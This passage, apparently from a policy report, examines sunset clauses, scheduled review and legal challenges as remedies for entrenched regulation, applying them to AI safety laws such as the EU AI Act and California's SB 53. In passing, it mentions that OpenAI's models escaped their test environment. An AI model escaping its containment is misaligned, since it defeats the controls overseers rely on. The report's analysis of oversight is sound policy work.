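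The last completed cycle was unusually small. Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) covers 12 entities, only three of which could expire. The legislature renewed the prison department and the information technology department. It abolished the Texas Lottery Commission, which the reviewers had found passive and without a clear vision, and gave its work to the state's licensing department. The lottery continued, with tighter limits on bulk ticket purchases and another review due in 2028–29.

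The Texas Ethics Commission went through the same review, but it has no expiry date. Its bill failed, so the agency continued without the reforms and will not face another review for 12 years. If it had been subject to abolition, its supporters would have needed that bill or another one to pass to keep the agency open.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7%) and abolished another 54 (9%) but transferred or merged their work. The commission also calculates that it has returned $17 for every dollar of its budget since 1985, though it has an interest in reporting a high return. It may be more useful to know that 80% of its recommendations since 2001 have become law. Agencies and their allies evidently fail to block some changes they oppose, although the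 commissioners, most of whom are legislators, may avoid recommending changes that have no chance of passing.

### What happened in the other states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 34 more states followed by the end of 1981. Common Cause, a citizens' group that had campaigned for these laws, then surveyed the officials who ran the reviews. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reported that states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies, ending almost one in five, changing one in three and leaving most of the others much as they were.

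Those closures were less impressive than they sound. Most states started with small regulatory boards, and some of the agencies were already inactive. Mississippi scheduled 16 for review in 1980 and found only one was functioning. The reviews also varied in quality. Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours in 1977 and did the same the next year. Half the states complained that reviews took too much time, and North Carolina dropped automatic termination in 1981.

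*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected later results from 11 states. Of 505 reviews, 104 (21%) ended in elimination. But 79 of the eliminations were in Ohio, which reviews many minor boards and temporary committees, and without Ohio the share falls to about 11%. Alaska renewed all 17 of the boards it reviewed, Connecticut all 12 and Arizona all nine. Five states had repealed their sunset laws by 2010, and Florida repealed its law in 2011.

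Renewing rules that are due to expire can become routine as well. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which wants stricter review, quotes a legal scholar's finding that Idaho's rules were "more or less automatically extended". A high renewal rate may reflect entrenchment, but it could also mean that most agencies are worth keeping. Agencies may also improve before a review to avoid trouble, and a third of the states told Common Cause they had seen this.

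It is unclear whether sunset laws make government cheaper. In the dissertation *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, Waller concluded that states with sunset programmes spent less and provided more services, and attributed this more to legislators' oversight than to the closure of agencies. But Baugus and Bose quote a simpler comparison from the same dissertation, in which the difference in spending was small enough to be due to chance.

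### A very large estimate

The most ambitious claim for sunset laws is that they made whole states richer. Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, studied state economies from 1963 onwards. Their main method compares income changes in states that had adopted a sunset law with those in states that had not. It assumes that, after adjusting for certain differences between the two groups, their incomes would have followed parallel trends without the laws. A second method compares one state with a weighted average of other states and measures how far they diverge.

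In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt puts the average gain at about 27% of real GDP per person, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. The gains tapered off after about five years. Quandt thinks this happened because the first reviews cleared out a backlog of low-value agencies and programmes, and agencies then learned to survive later ones. The estimate became "meaningfully smaller" when the researchers excluded states without a good match, and some groups of adopting states showed smaller or negative effects. For laws that put sunset dates on rules, only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person.

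A 27% gain over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year. American income per person has usually grown by about 2% a year, so a sunset law would have more than doubled a typical state's growth rate. It is hard to see how closing small boards could do that, since the professions under review included ones as small as horseshoeing in Illinois. Most states also adopted their laws within about five years of each other, while oil prices and migration to the South and West were changing state economies, so the effect of the laws is hard to separate from those changes. Oates and Wallis had the same difficulty when they tried to test Olson's theory on state growth.

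The number also depends on the method. The study's data description gives a gain of 59.8%, or $14,000 a person, while Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27% to 60%. Quandt is the Cicero Institute's chief economist, and the institute campaigns for states to adopt sunset provisions, as in Cicero Institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process*. The study may still be right, but the evidence for a modest early benefit is much stronger than for any particular number.

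### Temporary laws for new risks

Gersen bases his case for temporary laws more on information than on growth. When legislators know little about a new danger, their first law will probably contain mistakes, and an expiry date makes them reconsider it once they know more. The public may also overreact to a frightening event, and a temporary law lets legislators respond at once without committing themselves for decades.

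This argument suits AI well, but Gersen recognises its limits. If the original law was right, an expiry date creates extra work and lets opponents end the law by blocking its renewal. Legislators may also take less care over a law because it is temporary.

The US Congress has both renewed temporary laws and let them expire. In 2004 it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire, despite proposals to make it permanent. In March 2006, after an intense debate, it renewed most of the temporary provisions of the Patriot Act, which it had passed in response to the attacks of September 2001.

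An expiry date may also help a law to pass. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) examined bills from the 2007–2009 Congress. Sponsors often add an expiry date to a bill that is in trouble, so directly comparing bills with and without one would be misleading. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children each legislator had, which might affect the choice to add a date without otherwise affecting the bill's chances. They estimated that an expiry date raised the probability of passage by 60% on average, and by about 20% for the bills that had one.

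The assumption about children is the weak point, because family size could be related to a legislator's age, religion or party, all of which might affect a bill in other ways. The direction of the result is still plausible, since opponents who expect a second chance have less reason to keep fighting a bill. In AI, a safety law may sometimes be able to pass only if it is temporary.

### A planned closure and two accidental lapses

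Supporters of sunset clauses often cite the Civil Aeronautics Board as their first example. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the board's power over routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares a year later, and scheduled it to close on 1 January 1985, which it did. Other departments took over its remaining work, and the Federal Aviation Administration had been responsible for air safety all along.

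But Congress had already turned against the board when it chose the date. Even the board's chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, wanted to deregulate the airlines. The hard part, defeating the defenders of the old system, happened in 1978 under ordinary rules. The date gave airlines and staff time to adjust, and it required anyone who wanted to save the board to pass a new law. The date did not force a reluctant legislature to confront an agency that still had powerful supporters.

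Expiry can also remove a rule that nearly everyone wants. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required more than 3,000 American sites to protect their dangerous chemicals from terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, and the chemical industry supported renewal. Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without a full debate, the Senate left for its summer break, and the programme's authority ended on 28 July. Federal inspectors could no longer enforce the standards, and the government stopped screening the sites' workers against its terrorism database. Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme.

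The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share data about cyberattacks, has had similar trouble. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, during a fight over government funding. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and Congress has extended it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026.

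Thirty-five industry groups, including banks and utilities, want a long renewal of the cybersecurity information-sharing law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They have asked for a ten-year renewal and cited threats from AI as a reason to hurry (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Senator Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

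In the earlier arithmetic, high odds at four of the five points don't help if the odds at the fifth are close to zero. The law's beneficiaries are rich and well organised, yet they have been unable to secure a long-term renewal for more than a year. So a sunset clause can take blocking power away from the groups that profit from a rule. But it may give that power to a legislator who wants something else, and a safety rule with no organised defenders would be even easier to block for concessions.

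### Conditional expiry for energy rules

In April 2025, President Trump tried to impose sunset clauses without legislators, ordering the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Energy and several other bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to put expiry dates on many of their energy rules. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act* describes the terms. Existing rules would expire after a year unless the agency asked for public comments and found that an extension was warranted. Agencies could extend a rule as often as they liked, for up to five years at a time. New rules would also last no more than five years. The order exempted permitting systems authorised by statute.

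The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity markets and gas pipelines, attached expiry dates to 53 rules in October 2025. Internal documents from that summer had included some of its most important orders, but the final list contained none of its significant orders from the last 25 years, according to *FERC to sunset 53 regulations under Trump executive order* (Camacho, 2025). Most of the listed rules were outdated administrative requirements, such as supplying certain notices on floppy disks, according to Crowell & Moring's *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations*. The commission later removed the expiry date from one rule after a critical comment. The one-year period for the others ended on 5 December 2026.

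The Department of Energy got less far with a rule it issued in May 2026 to put one-year expiry dates on 21 sections of its regulations. It used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes. Critics objected, and one commenter pointed out that the sections could expire even if the department never held the comment periods it had promised. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that an identical proposal remained pending.

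That objection concerns the main difference from Texas. An American agency normally has to repeal a rule through ordinary rulemaking, and opponents can then challenge its reasons in court. Under the order, officials could end a rule by letting its sunset date pass. This gives more power to the agency's leaders, who may be the ones blocking change. It also lets them choose which rules to expose to expiry, and FERC chose rules that hardly anyone would defend. In a 1982 passage that Gersen quotes, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar complaint about state sunset laws, guessing that the trivial regulations they abolished would have gone anyway.

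### Lobbying at every renewal

Critics of temporary laws worry that each expiry date starts another round of lobbying and fundraising, because legislators can collect from a group at every renewal instead of only once, as they would for a permanent law. Gersen accepts that a series of short deals could bring legislators more in total than one long deal, even if each is worth less. For the six laboratories, a five-year renewal is worth $49 million in total, or about $8 million each, and legislators would know how much each laboratory had to lose.

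One reply is that laboratories would also have to defend a permanent rule by lobbying against every repeal bill, and would have spent more to get it in the first place. Alexander Hamilton offered another reply in 1787, when he defended the American constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He expected each renewal to attract public attention and give the opposition a chance to warn people. Gersen adds that repeated dealings should discourage lobbyists from misleading legislators, who can punish a group that did so last time.

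The state survey gives little support to Hamilton's hope. In 70% of states, 25 people or fewer attended the average public hearing. A third of the respondents said they heard about sunset issues only from the licensed professions, and pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected reviewers' advice. The repeated dealings that Gersen says encourage honesty also sustain the unwritten bargains in Martimort's model.

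The objection is therefore strongest where the public ignores the renewal and the evidence comes from the beneficiaries. Texas reduces the second problem by having its own staff investigate before anyone votes. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, proposes reducing the number of renewal fights instead. An agency's inspector general would check the costs and benefits of major rules at regular intervals, and the agency would have to rescind, change or rejustify a rule only if it had done more harm than good. Legislators and lobbyists would then have no occasion to bargain over a rule that was working.

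### Expiry dates in AI laws

Two of the main AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, stay in force until legislators change them. Several other American measures from 2025 have expiry dates, but what would expire differs considerably from one measure to another.

| Measure | Term | What would lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI Policy Act | Originally to May 2025, now to July 2027 | The state's AI policy office and its programme for testing AI products under relaxed rules |
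| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Seven years | Compulsory federal testing of advanced AI |
| SANDBOX Act (Senate bill) | Twelve years | A programme of waivers from federal rules for AI companies |
| Moratorium in the House budget bill | Ten years | A ban on enforcing many state AI laws |

Utah's law is the only one of the four that has reached an expiry date. The legislature renewed it for about two years and, in the same session, narrowed the state's rules on when businesses must tell customers they are dealing with AI. This is roughly how a sunset clause is supposed to work, although the law is modest and had few opponents.

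The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium in July 2025. Its ten-year limit would have made little practical difference because the leading models change every few months, and Gersen's analysis suggests that companies would have treated the moratorium as permanent. Its expiry would have restored state regulation, so a sunset clause does not always favour companies that want fewer rules. Only the Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have let a safety test lapse.

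It is hard to choose how long an AI law should run before it expires. In the earlier example, better algorithms took a dangerous model below California's threshold in about 21 months, so a seven-year term could leave a rule out of date for most of its life. Shorter terms create more chances for a law to lapse by accident. If each renewal succeeds 77% of the time, a law with a ten-year term has a 77% chance of lasting past its tenth year. A law with a two-year term needs five renewals to last that long, so its chance is only 27%.

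Legislators could reduce that risk by making approval of the testing method expire while keeping the duty to test permanent. Suppose the law always required developers to test for chemical-weapons dangers, but approval of the 500-question test expired every two years. If the approval weren't renewed in time, a named agency would choose the test, and developers would still have to test forty models a year. The laboratories could no longer warn legislators that the only alternative to their test was no test, so they would have to argue that it was better than the university group's.

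## Scheduled review and rules designed to be revised

An approval that lapses every two years forces someone to look at the test again. Scheduled review has a similar aim but leaves the rule in force while an agency or legislature re-examines it, so people don't lose protection because one senator blocked a renewal. But a reviewer can find a rule badly out of date and still change nothing.

### What a review needs in order to change anything

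A review needs a set date, new data, a reviewer who did not write the rule, and the power to amend the rule. If any of these is missing, the chemical-weapons test could stay in place.

Suppose the agency only has to review the test "from time to time". Its staff will always have something more urgent to do, and the six laboratories have no reason to remind them. A fixed date helps but still allows delay. If reviews come every five years and the university group's finding arrives at a random point in the cycle, two and a half years will pass on average before anyone has to consider it.

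Suppose the review starts on time but the only data are the laboratories' own results, which show that all forty models passed. This looks like success. To find out whether it is, the reviewer would need someone to fund experiments in which novices seek dangerous help from models that have passed.

If the official who chose the test also runs the review, she has to announce her own mistake when the test proves to be a bad one. An independent reviewer who reaches the right conclusion may only be able to send it to the legislature, where the laboratories can block the reform in a single committee.

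In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen searched American environmental, health and safety regulation for programmes that both revised their rules in response to new knowledge and took steps to produce that knowledge. They found only a handful. A law that requires a review every five years but funds no research would meet only half of their definition. Their survey was preliminary, so it suggests that the practice is rare but gives only a rough idea of how rare.

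### Air-quality standards and missed deadlines

Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national limits on six common air pollutants every five years. A committee of outside scientists advises on the evidence. The head of the EPA then decides whether to change a limit, through ordinary rulemaking and without a vote in Congress. As written, the law meets all four conditions.

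The EPA still missed many of the deadlines. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre. Six of the five-year deadlines passed in that time, while researchers found that lead harms children at much lower levels than they had thought. The EPA acted after an environmental group sued and a court set a timetable.

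Lawsuits also led to the limits on fine particles, which come mainly from burning fuel. The American Lung Association won a court-ordered deadline in the 1990s, and the EPA issued its first fine-particle limit in 1997. Industry critics attacked the health studies behind it because outsiders could not see the raw data. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, reanalysed the data and largely confirmed the results in 2000. The EPA lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms to 12 in 2012, again under a court deadline, and to 9 in 2024.

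The reviewers' independence was also fragile. In 2018 the EPA's leadership dismissed the specialist panel that was helping to review the particle limits. Its members met anyway and recommended a tighter limit, but the agency kept the old one in 2020. The next administration reopened the question. The review system did produce large changes, but often years late and usually because outsiders could enforce the deadline.

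### Drug-review fees

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing new drugs, in return for the agency's commitment to faster reviews. The authority to charge expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022. The fees paid for more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved in the first decade.

Each renewal has given Congress a chance to correct the terms. At first the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. Congress allowed some of this in 2002 and much more in 2007, three years after the manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

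The speed may have compromised safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data.

The renewals also give industry a say, because FDA officials negotiate the commitments with drug companies' trade associations before sending Congress a package. Since 2007 the agency has had to consult patient and consumer groups regularly and publish minutes of the negotiations. But fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the drug-review programme, so rejecting the package close to the deadline would put reviewers' jobs at risk. That gives Congress a strong reason to accept most of what the agency and the companies have agreed. An AI testing body that depended on developers' fees would be in the same position at every renewal.

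### Recombinant DNA

The American guidelines on recombinant DNA come closest to what supporters of planned revision have in mind. Biologists had recently learned to join genes from different species when, in 1974, leading members of the field asked their colleagues to halt some experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976. These banned some experiments and sorted the rest by risk, requiring sealed high-containment laboratories for the most dangerous.

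Evidence about the risks began to emerge in 1977, when infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* in common use was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus into these bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterward, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no advance approval.

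An advisory committee recommended each change to the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, the NIH published it for comment, and the director decided whether to adopt it. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 but passed none. If it had written the 1976 containment levels into law, it would have had to pass another law each time they were relaxed.

The case was easy in some respects. The people with the most at stake were scientists who wanted looser rules, and many of them sat on the committee, although the government added more public members in 1978. Nobody had built a business on the strict rules. A laboratory strain of bacteria also stays much the same from year to year, so reassuring experimental results remain useful, whereas such results for an AI model may provide little evidence about the model that replaces it four months later.

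### Australia's review of 1,800 laws

In April 1995 Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on a National Competition Policy, under which they would review about 1,800 laws that restricted competition. The agreement reversed the usual burden of proof. Governments were supposed to remove a restriction unless a review showed that it did the community more good than harm and that nothing less restrictive would achieve the same aim. If they kept a restriction, they had to review it again at least every ten years.

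The federal government paid the states and territories about A$5.7 billion between 1997 and 2006 for carrying out the wider reform programme. A separate body, the National Competition Council, assessed their progress and could recommend deductions from the payments. Governments missed the original deadline of 2000 but had dealt with most of the list by 2005. Their reforms included ending the price controls that had protected dairy farmers.

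Australia's Productivity Commission, a government research body, estimated in 2005 that changes in productivity and prices in industries such as electricity and telecommunications had raised national output by 2.5%. That figure is weak evidence of what the 1,800 reviews achieved, because many of the gains came from restructuring public utilities. The reviews also failed in some industries. Pharmacists largely kept the rules that stopped outsiders from owning pharmacies, and taxi-licence holders in most places kept limits on new licences. Olson would have predicted their success, because both were small groups whose members each had a lot to lose.

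### What the successful cases have in common

| | New evidence | Who could change the rule | Cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | Health research, which outside scientists assessed | EPA, by rulemaking | Lawsuits over late reviews |
| Drug fees | Review times and safety problems | Congress | FDA would lose its fees |
| Recombinant DNA | Experiments and expert meetings | NIH director | Researchers could not do their work |
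| Australian laws | A separate review of each law | Each legislature | States could lose federal payments |

In all four cases, someone produced evidence independently of the people who profited from the old rule. Delay also hurt a person or body with the power to act. An agency could amend some of the rules without a new statute. When only legislators could make the change, they acted because money was at stake.

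Having a separate reviewer mattered less than one might expect. The NIH wrote the DNA guidelines and then relaxed them, and the FDA negotiates the terms of its own funding. But both agencies were mostly making changes that an organised industry or profession wanted. With lead, the evidence supported a stricter rule that would cost companies money, and an outsider had to sue to get the change. These four famous cases cannot prove a general rule, since nobody has compared them with a proper sample of failed reviews.

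### Schrepel's fourteen criteria

In *Adaptive Regulation*, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) examined whether European law is built to be revised. He checked eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024, covering platforms, data, chips, cybersecurity and AI, against fourteen criteria. The criteria fall into four groups, and the AI Act does well on some and badly on others.

| What Schrepel looked for | What the AI Act has |
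|---|---|
| **Monitoring:** a duty to collect data, real-time data, machine-readable reports | Annual reports on a few subjects, but no real-time or machine-readable reporting |
| **Triggers:** defined indicators, fixed review dates, a duty to review | Indicators and several review dates, but wide discretion over what follows |
| **Amendment:** the procedure, powers short of new legislation, which parts can change, whether rules can get both stricter and looser | The Commission can amend annexes and some procedures, while core definitions need legislation |
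| **Learning:** a body to propose changes, who can start them, consultation, impact assessment | Three bodies that feed in experience and unusually wide consultation, but only the Commission can start a formal change |

The Act does well compared with the other seven laws. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) cites Schrepel for the view that it is potentially among the most adaptive of the EU's digital laws. Only the Chips Act has comparable indicators, and no other law in the group gives an expert board such a clear role in proposing amendments.

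Schrepel still criticizes it severely in a shorter article, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025). Only the Commission can start changes, which he calls a single point of failure because national authorities may notice a problem first but can only advise. He thinks annual reviews are too slow for AI, let alone four-yearly ones. He also finds that most of the eight laws call for the Commission to act "where appropriate" but set no threshold at which it must.

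Two of his complaints about the AI Act are overstated. He writes that under the Act the Commission "may", not "shall", propose amendments when technology changes. But Article 112 provides that the Commission "shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals". This is a duty of a kind, though only slightly stronger than "may", because the Commission decides what is necessary. He also says the Commission can add uses to the list of high-risk AI systems but not remove them. Article 7(3), however, lets it remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

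His best argument comes from the Act's history. The first draft, in April 2021, based duties on what an AI system was for, such as medicine or policing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could be used for almost anything, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models, which they could do because the Act had not yet passed. If it had been in force, an official with power to update the annexes could not have fixed the problem, because the fault lay in the Act's basic categories.

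Schrepel would keep basic rights and definitions in legislation but move technical thresholds into rules that officials can change faster. He would let several bodies start a review. For example, a group of countries with at least 35% of the EU's population could petition for one. Measurable events, such as a rise in harmful incidents, could also trigger a review automatically. Regulators would then have to propose a change or explain why they are keeping the rule.

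That last duty would help against entrenchment. In the chemical-weapons example, the agency would have to explain publicly why it was keeping a test that missed dangerous models, and anyone could compare its reasons with the laboratories' lobbying. An automatic trigger is harder to design. If the agency had to review the test once fewer than 5% of models failed, the trigger would have fired by the fifth year. But a low failure rate could also mean that the models were safe, and the laboratories, which run the test, could keep the rate above 5% by occasionally failing a model.

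Schrepel recognises that constantly changing rules would make it hard for companies to plan, and that consultation brings a risk of capture. A more basic limit is that his criteria describe what a law permits but do not measure whether anyone revised a rule in time.

### The AI Act's review calendar

*Article 112* sets out the calendar:

- **Every year**, the Commission assesses whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses.
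- **By August 2028**, it reports on the wider headings in the high-risk list, on transparency duties and on supervision, and repeats this every four years. It also evaluates the AI Office.
- **By August 2029**, and every four years after that, it reports on the whole Act, with proposed amendments where appropriate.
- **By August 2031**, it assesses how enforcement has worked.

The Act sets clear dates for its reviews but does less to make them independent. The Commission proposed the Act, enforces its rules on general-purpose models and reviews those rules. In 2028 it will also evaluate the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Reports due every four years from 2028 must cover regulators' resources, fines, technical standards and the number of new companies entering the market. The last of these is one of the four signs of entrenchment. The Act sets no threshold for any of the items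 in these reports that would require the Commission to act.

In November 2026, the AI Office gave the EU AI Act's Advisory Forum an overview of new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). One of the forum's co-chairs represents commercial interests and the other represents non-commercial interests.

The annual review does not cover the 10^25 FLOP threshold for models that pose systemic risk. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, but it has no fixed date for checking whether an update is needed until the general report of 2029. In the earlier example, better algorithms brought a dangerous model below a threshold in 21 months.

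The procedure is fairly quick. Under the amended Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object to a delegated act, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. This is the opposite of a sunset clause, because inaction preserves the power to revise. Schrepel warns in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that delegated acts are often slow and political in practice.

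### The omnibus of 2026

The first real revision of the AI Act came ahead of this schedule. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems had been due to begin six days after that.

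The omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It softened the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI and extended relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. Other changes made the law stricter. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such material. The AI Office gained wider powers to inspect and fine companies.

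The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, the national authorities that would supervise the companies were also late, and compliance had become more of a burden than expected. These are facts about how the law was working, and enforcing duties before the standards existed would have made little sense.

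But planned review explains little of the change. The report on the whole Act was not due for three more years, and the high-risk rules had never applied, so nobody had data on what they achieved. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* (2026) objected that the package made substantive changes without properly assessing their effects. The Commission's plan leaves the wider examination of how the EU's digital laws work together to a second step (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so the amendments came before the evidence that might have guided them.

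The timing suggests that the new bans did not come from review, though the link is stronger here because the regulation cites the annual review duty under Article 112 in justifying them. Negotiators agreed on the omnibus on 7 May 2026, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the first annual report, the European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l’article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026), did not reach the Council until 20 May. The spread of "nudification" apps had already given negotiators a reason to adopt the bans.

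Outside pressure was heavy. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness shaped the debate, had called for a pause. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argued in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the result weakened the Act and encouraged more industry lobbying. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained from the other side that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, wrote that industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow.

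So the AI Act was not entrenched in 2026. The EU loosened some of its rules and tightened others within months, because opponents pushed for changes and preparations for the Act were late. The EU's ability to revise a rule just because the evidence has changed, without pressure from a deadline, a strong lobby or a public scandal, has not yet been tested.

### California's annual recommendations

California will soon face a small version of that test. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider every year whether the law's definitions of frontier models and covered developers still fit the technology, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department did not write the law, and it must consider scientific work and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers.

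If the department concludes that 10^26 FLOP is the wrong threshold, legislators can ignore that conclusion without penalty, whereas an Australian state risked losing federal money. The duty also doesn't cover the definition of a reportable incident, so the department need not examine the gap that LawAI found after OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment. Recording the time between the first recommendation to change a definition and the legislature's response would directly measure how long the rules lag behind the evidence.

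### Using AI to review old rules

Reviews fail partly because reading thousands of pages of rules is slow and dull. In July 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin tried to speed this up by ordering a pilot in which AI agents would scan the state's regulations and guidance. The agents would flag rules that went further than the statute required, duplicated one another or used needlessly complicated language. Officials would then decide what to change.

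The pilot's effect is hard to isolate. Virginia's agencies had been working since 2022 to cut regulatory requirements by a quarter, and when Youngkin launched the pilot, he announced that they had already passed that target. Most of that reduction therefore happened without the new software.

The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had tried using an AI tool to make decisions on its regulations, and that the tool had covered more than 1,000 sections in under two weeks. An employee told the paper that the tool made several mistakes, including marking correct legal wording as wrong. Today's models would probably make fewer such errors, but a reviewer still has to check their work, which reduces the time saved.

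Both trials compared rules with statutes or with other rules, but finding an outdated safety test means checking a rule against real-world evidence. Software could, for example, read new research every week and flag any result that contradicts officials' reasons for the test. An understaffed body such as the American testing centre could benefit greatly from this. It would need to choose the software carefully, because a developer whose models had to pass the test might also have built the model reviewing that test.

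## Who can challenge a regulator: courts, outside groups and competing evaluators

A reviewer who depends on the regulator or on a developer may overlook a rule's faults, so it matters whether anyone else can raise them. Contestability is the ability of outsiders to challenge a regulator's decisions or evidence, or to compete for its functions. For example, a university group with a better chemical-weapons test could sue the agency that rejected the test, argue for it in official consultations, or become a rival evaluator.

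### Suing over a rule that nobody will change

In the United States, a company can ask a federal court to strike down a rule that harms it, usually by arguing that the agency exceeded its powers or gave poor reasons for the rule. An outsider facing an entrenched rule must instead challenge the agency's refusal to act. Such a case is harder to win, because the outsider must show a concrete injury of its own and courts let agencies decide which problems to tackle first.

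The best-known success took more than ten years. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 1999 to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused in 2003. The Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the agency's reasons for refusing were inadequate, and the first limits followed in 2010. The Court allowed the case partly because Massachusetts, which was losing coastline, had joined it. A university group would struggle to show a comparable injury from an outdated test.

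Courts can also stop a regulator that wants to change. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a court threw out most of the ban because the EPA had not properly considered less burdensome options. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last type still in use, until 2024, after Congress had rewritten the law.

A lawsuit can be profitable even for a side that expects to lose. Suppose the agency replaces the 500-question test, the six laboratories sue, and a judge suspends the new test for the 18 months the case takes. The laboratories collect another $18 million in rent during that time. If their lawyers cost $2 million, they finish $16 million ahead despite losing the case. If the judge lets the new test start at once, they still pay the $2 million but collect no extra rent.

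### The end of deference to agencies

From 1984 to 2024, American judges followed *Chevron* deference, a doctrine under which they accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, examined 1,558 agency readings in appeals court cases between 2003 and 2013 and found that the courts upheld 71%. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when judges applied the doctrine than when they did not. The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

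Agencies seem to be losing somewhat more often. Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* found that agencies won 52 of 91 decisions (57%) in the first 14 months after the ruling. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the drop as a sign that the ruling is working. But with a sample of 91, the win rate could be off by ten points either way by chance, and a Justice Department lawyer described win rates as "pretty consistent" in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published decisions, warns that win rates are hard to interpret. For example, if agencies responded to the ruling by writing more cautious rules, they might win as often as before even though the law had become less favorable to them.

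The change could make old rules harder to update. Under *Chevron*, an agency could adopt a new reading of an ambiguous statute when circumstances changed. Now, once a court has decided on the best reading, the agency must follow it unless a higher court or Congress overrides it. The loss may be small, because agencies seldom used this freedom. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes research by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack on regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld under *Chevron* between 2004 and 2024. Agencies rarely reversed their position afterwards.

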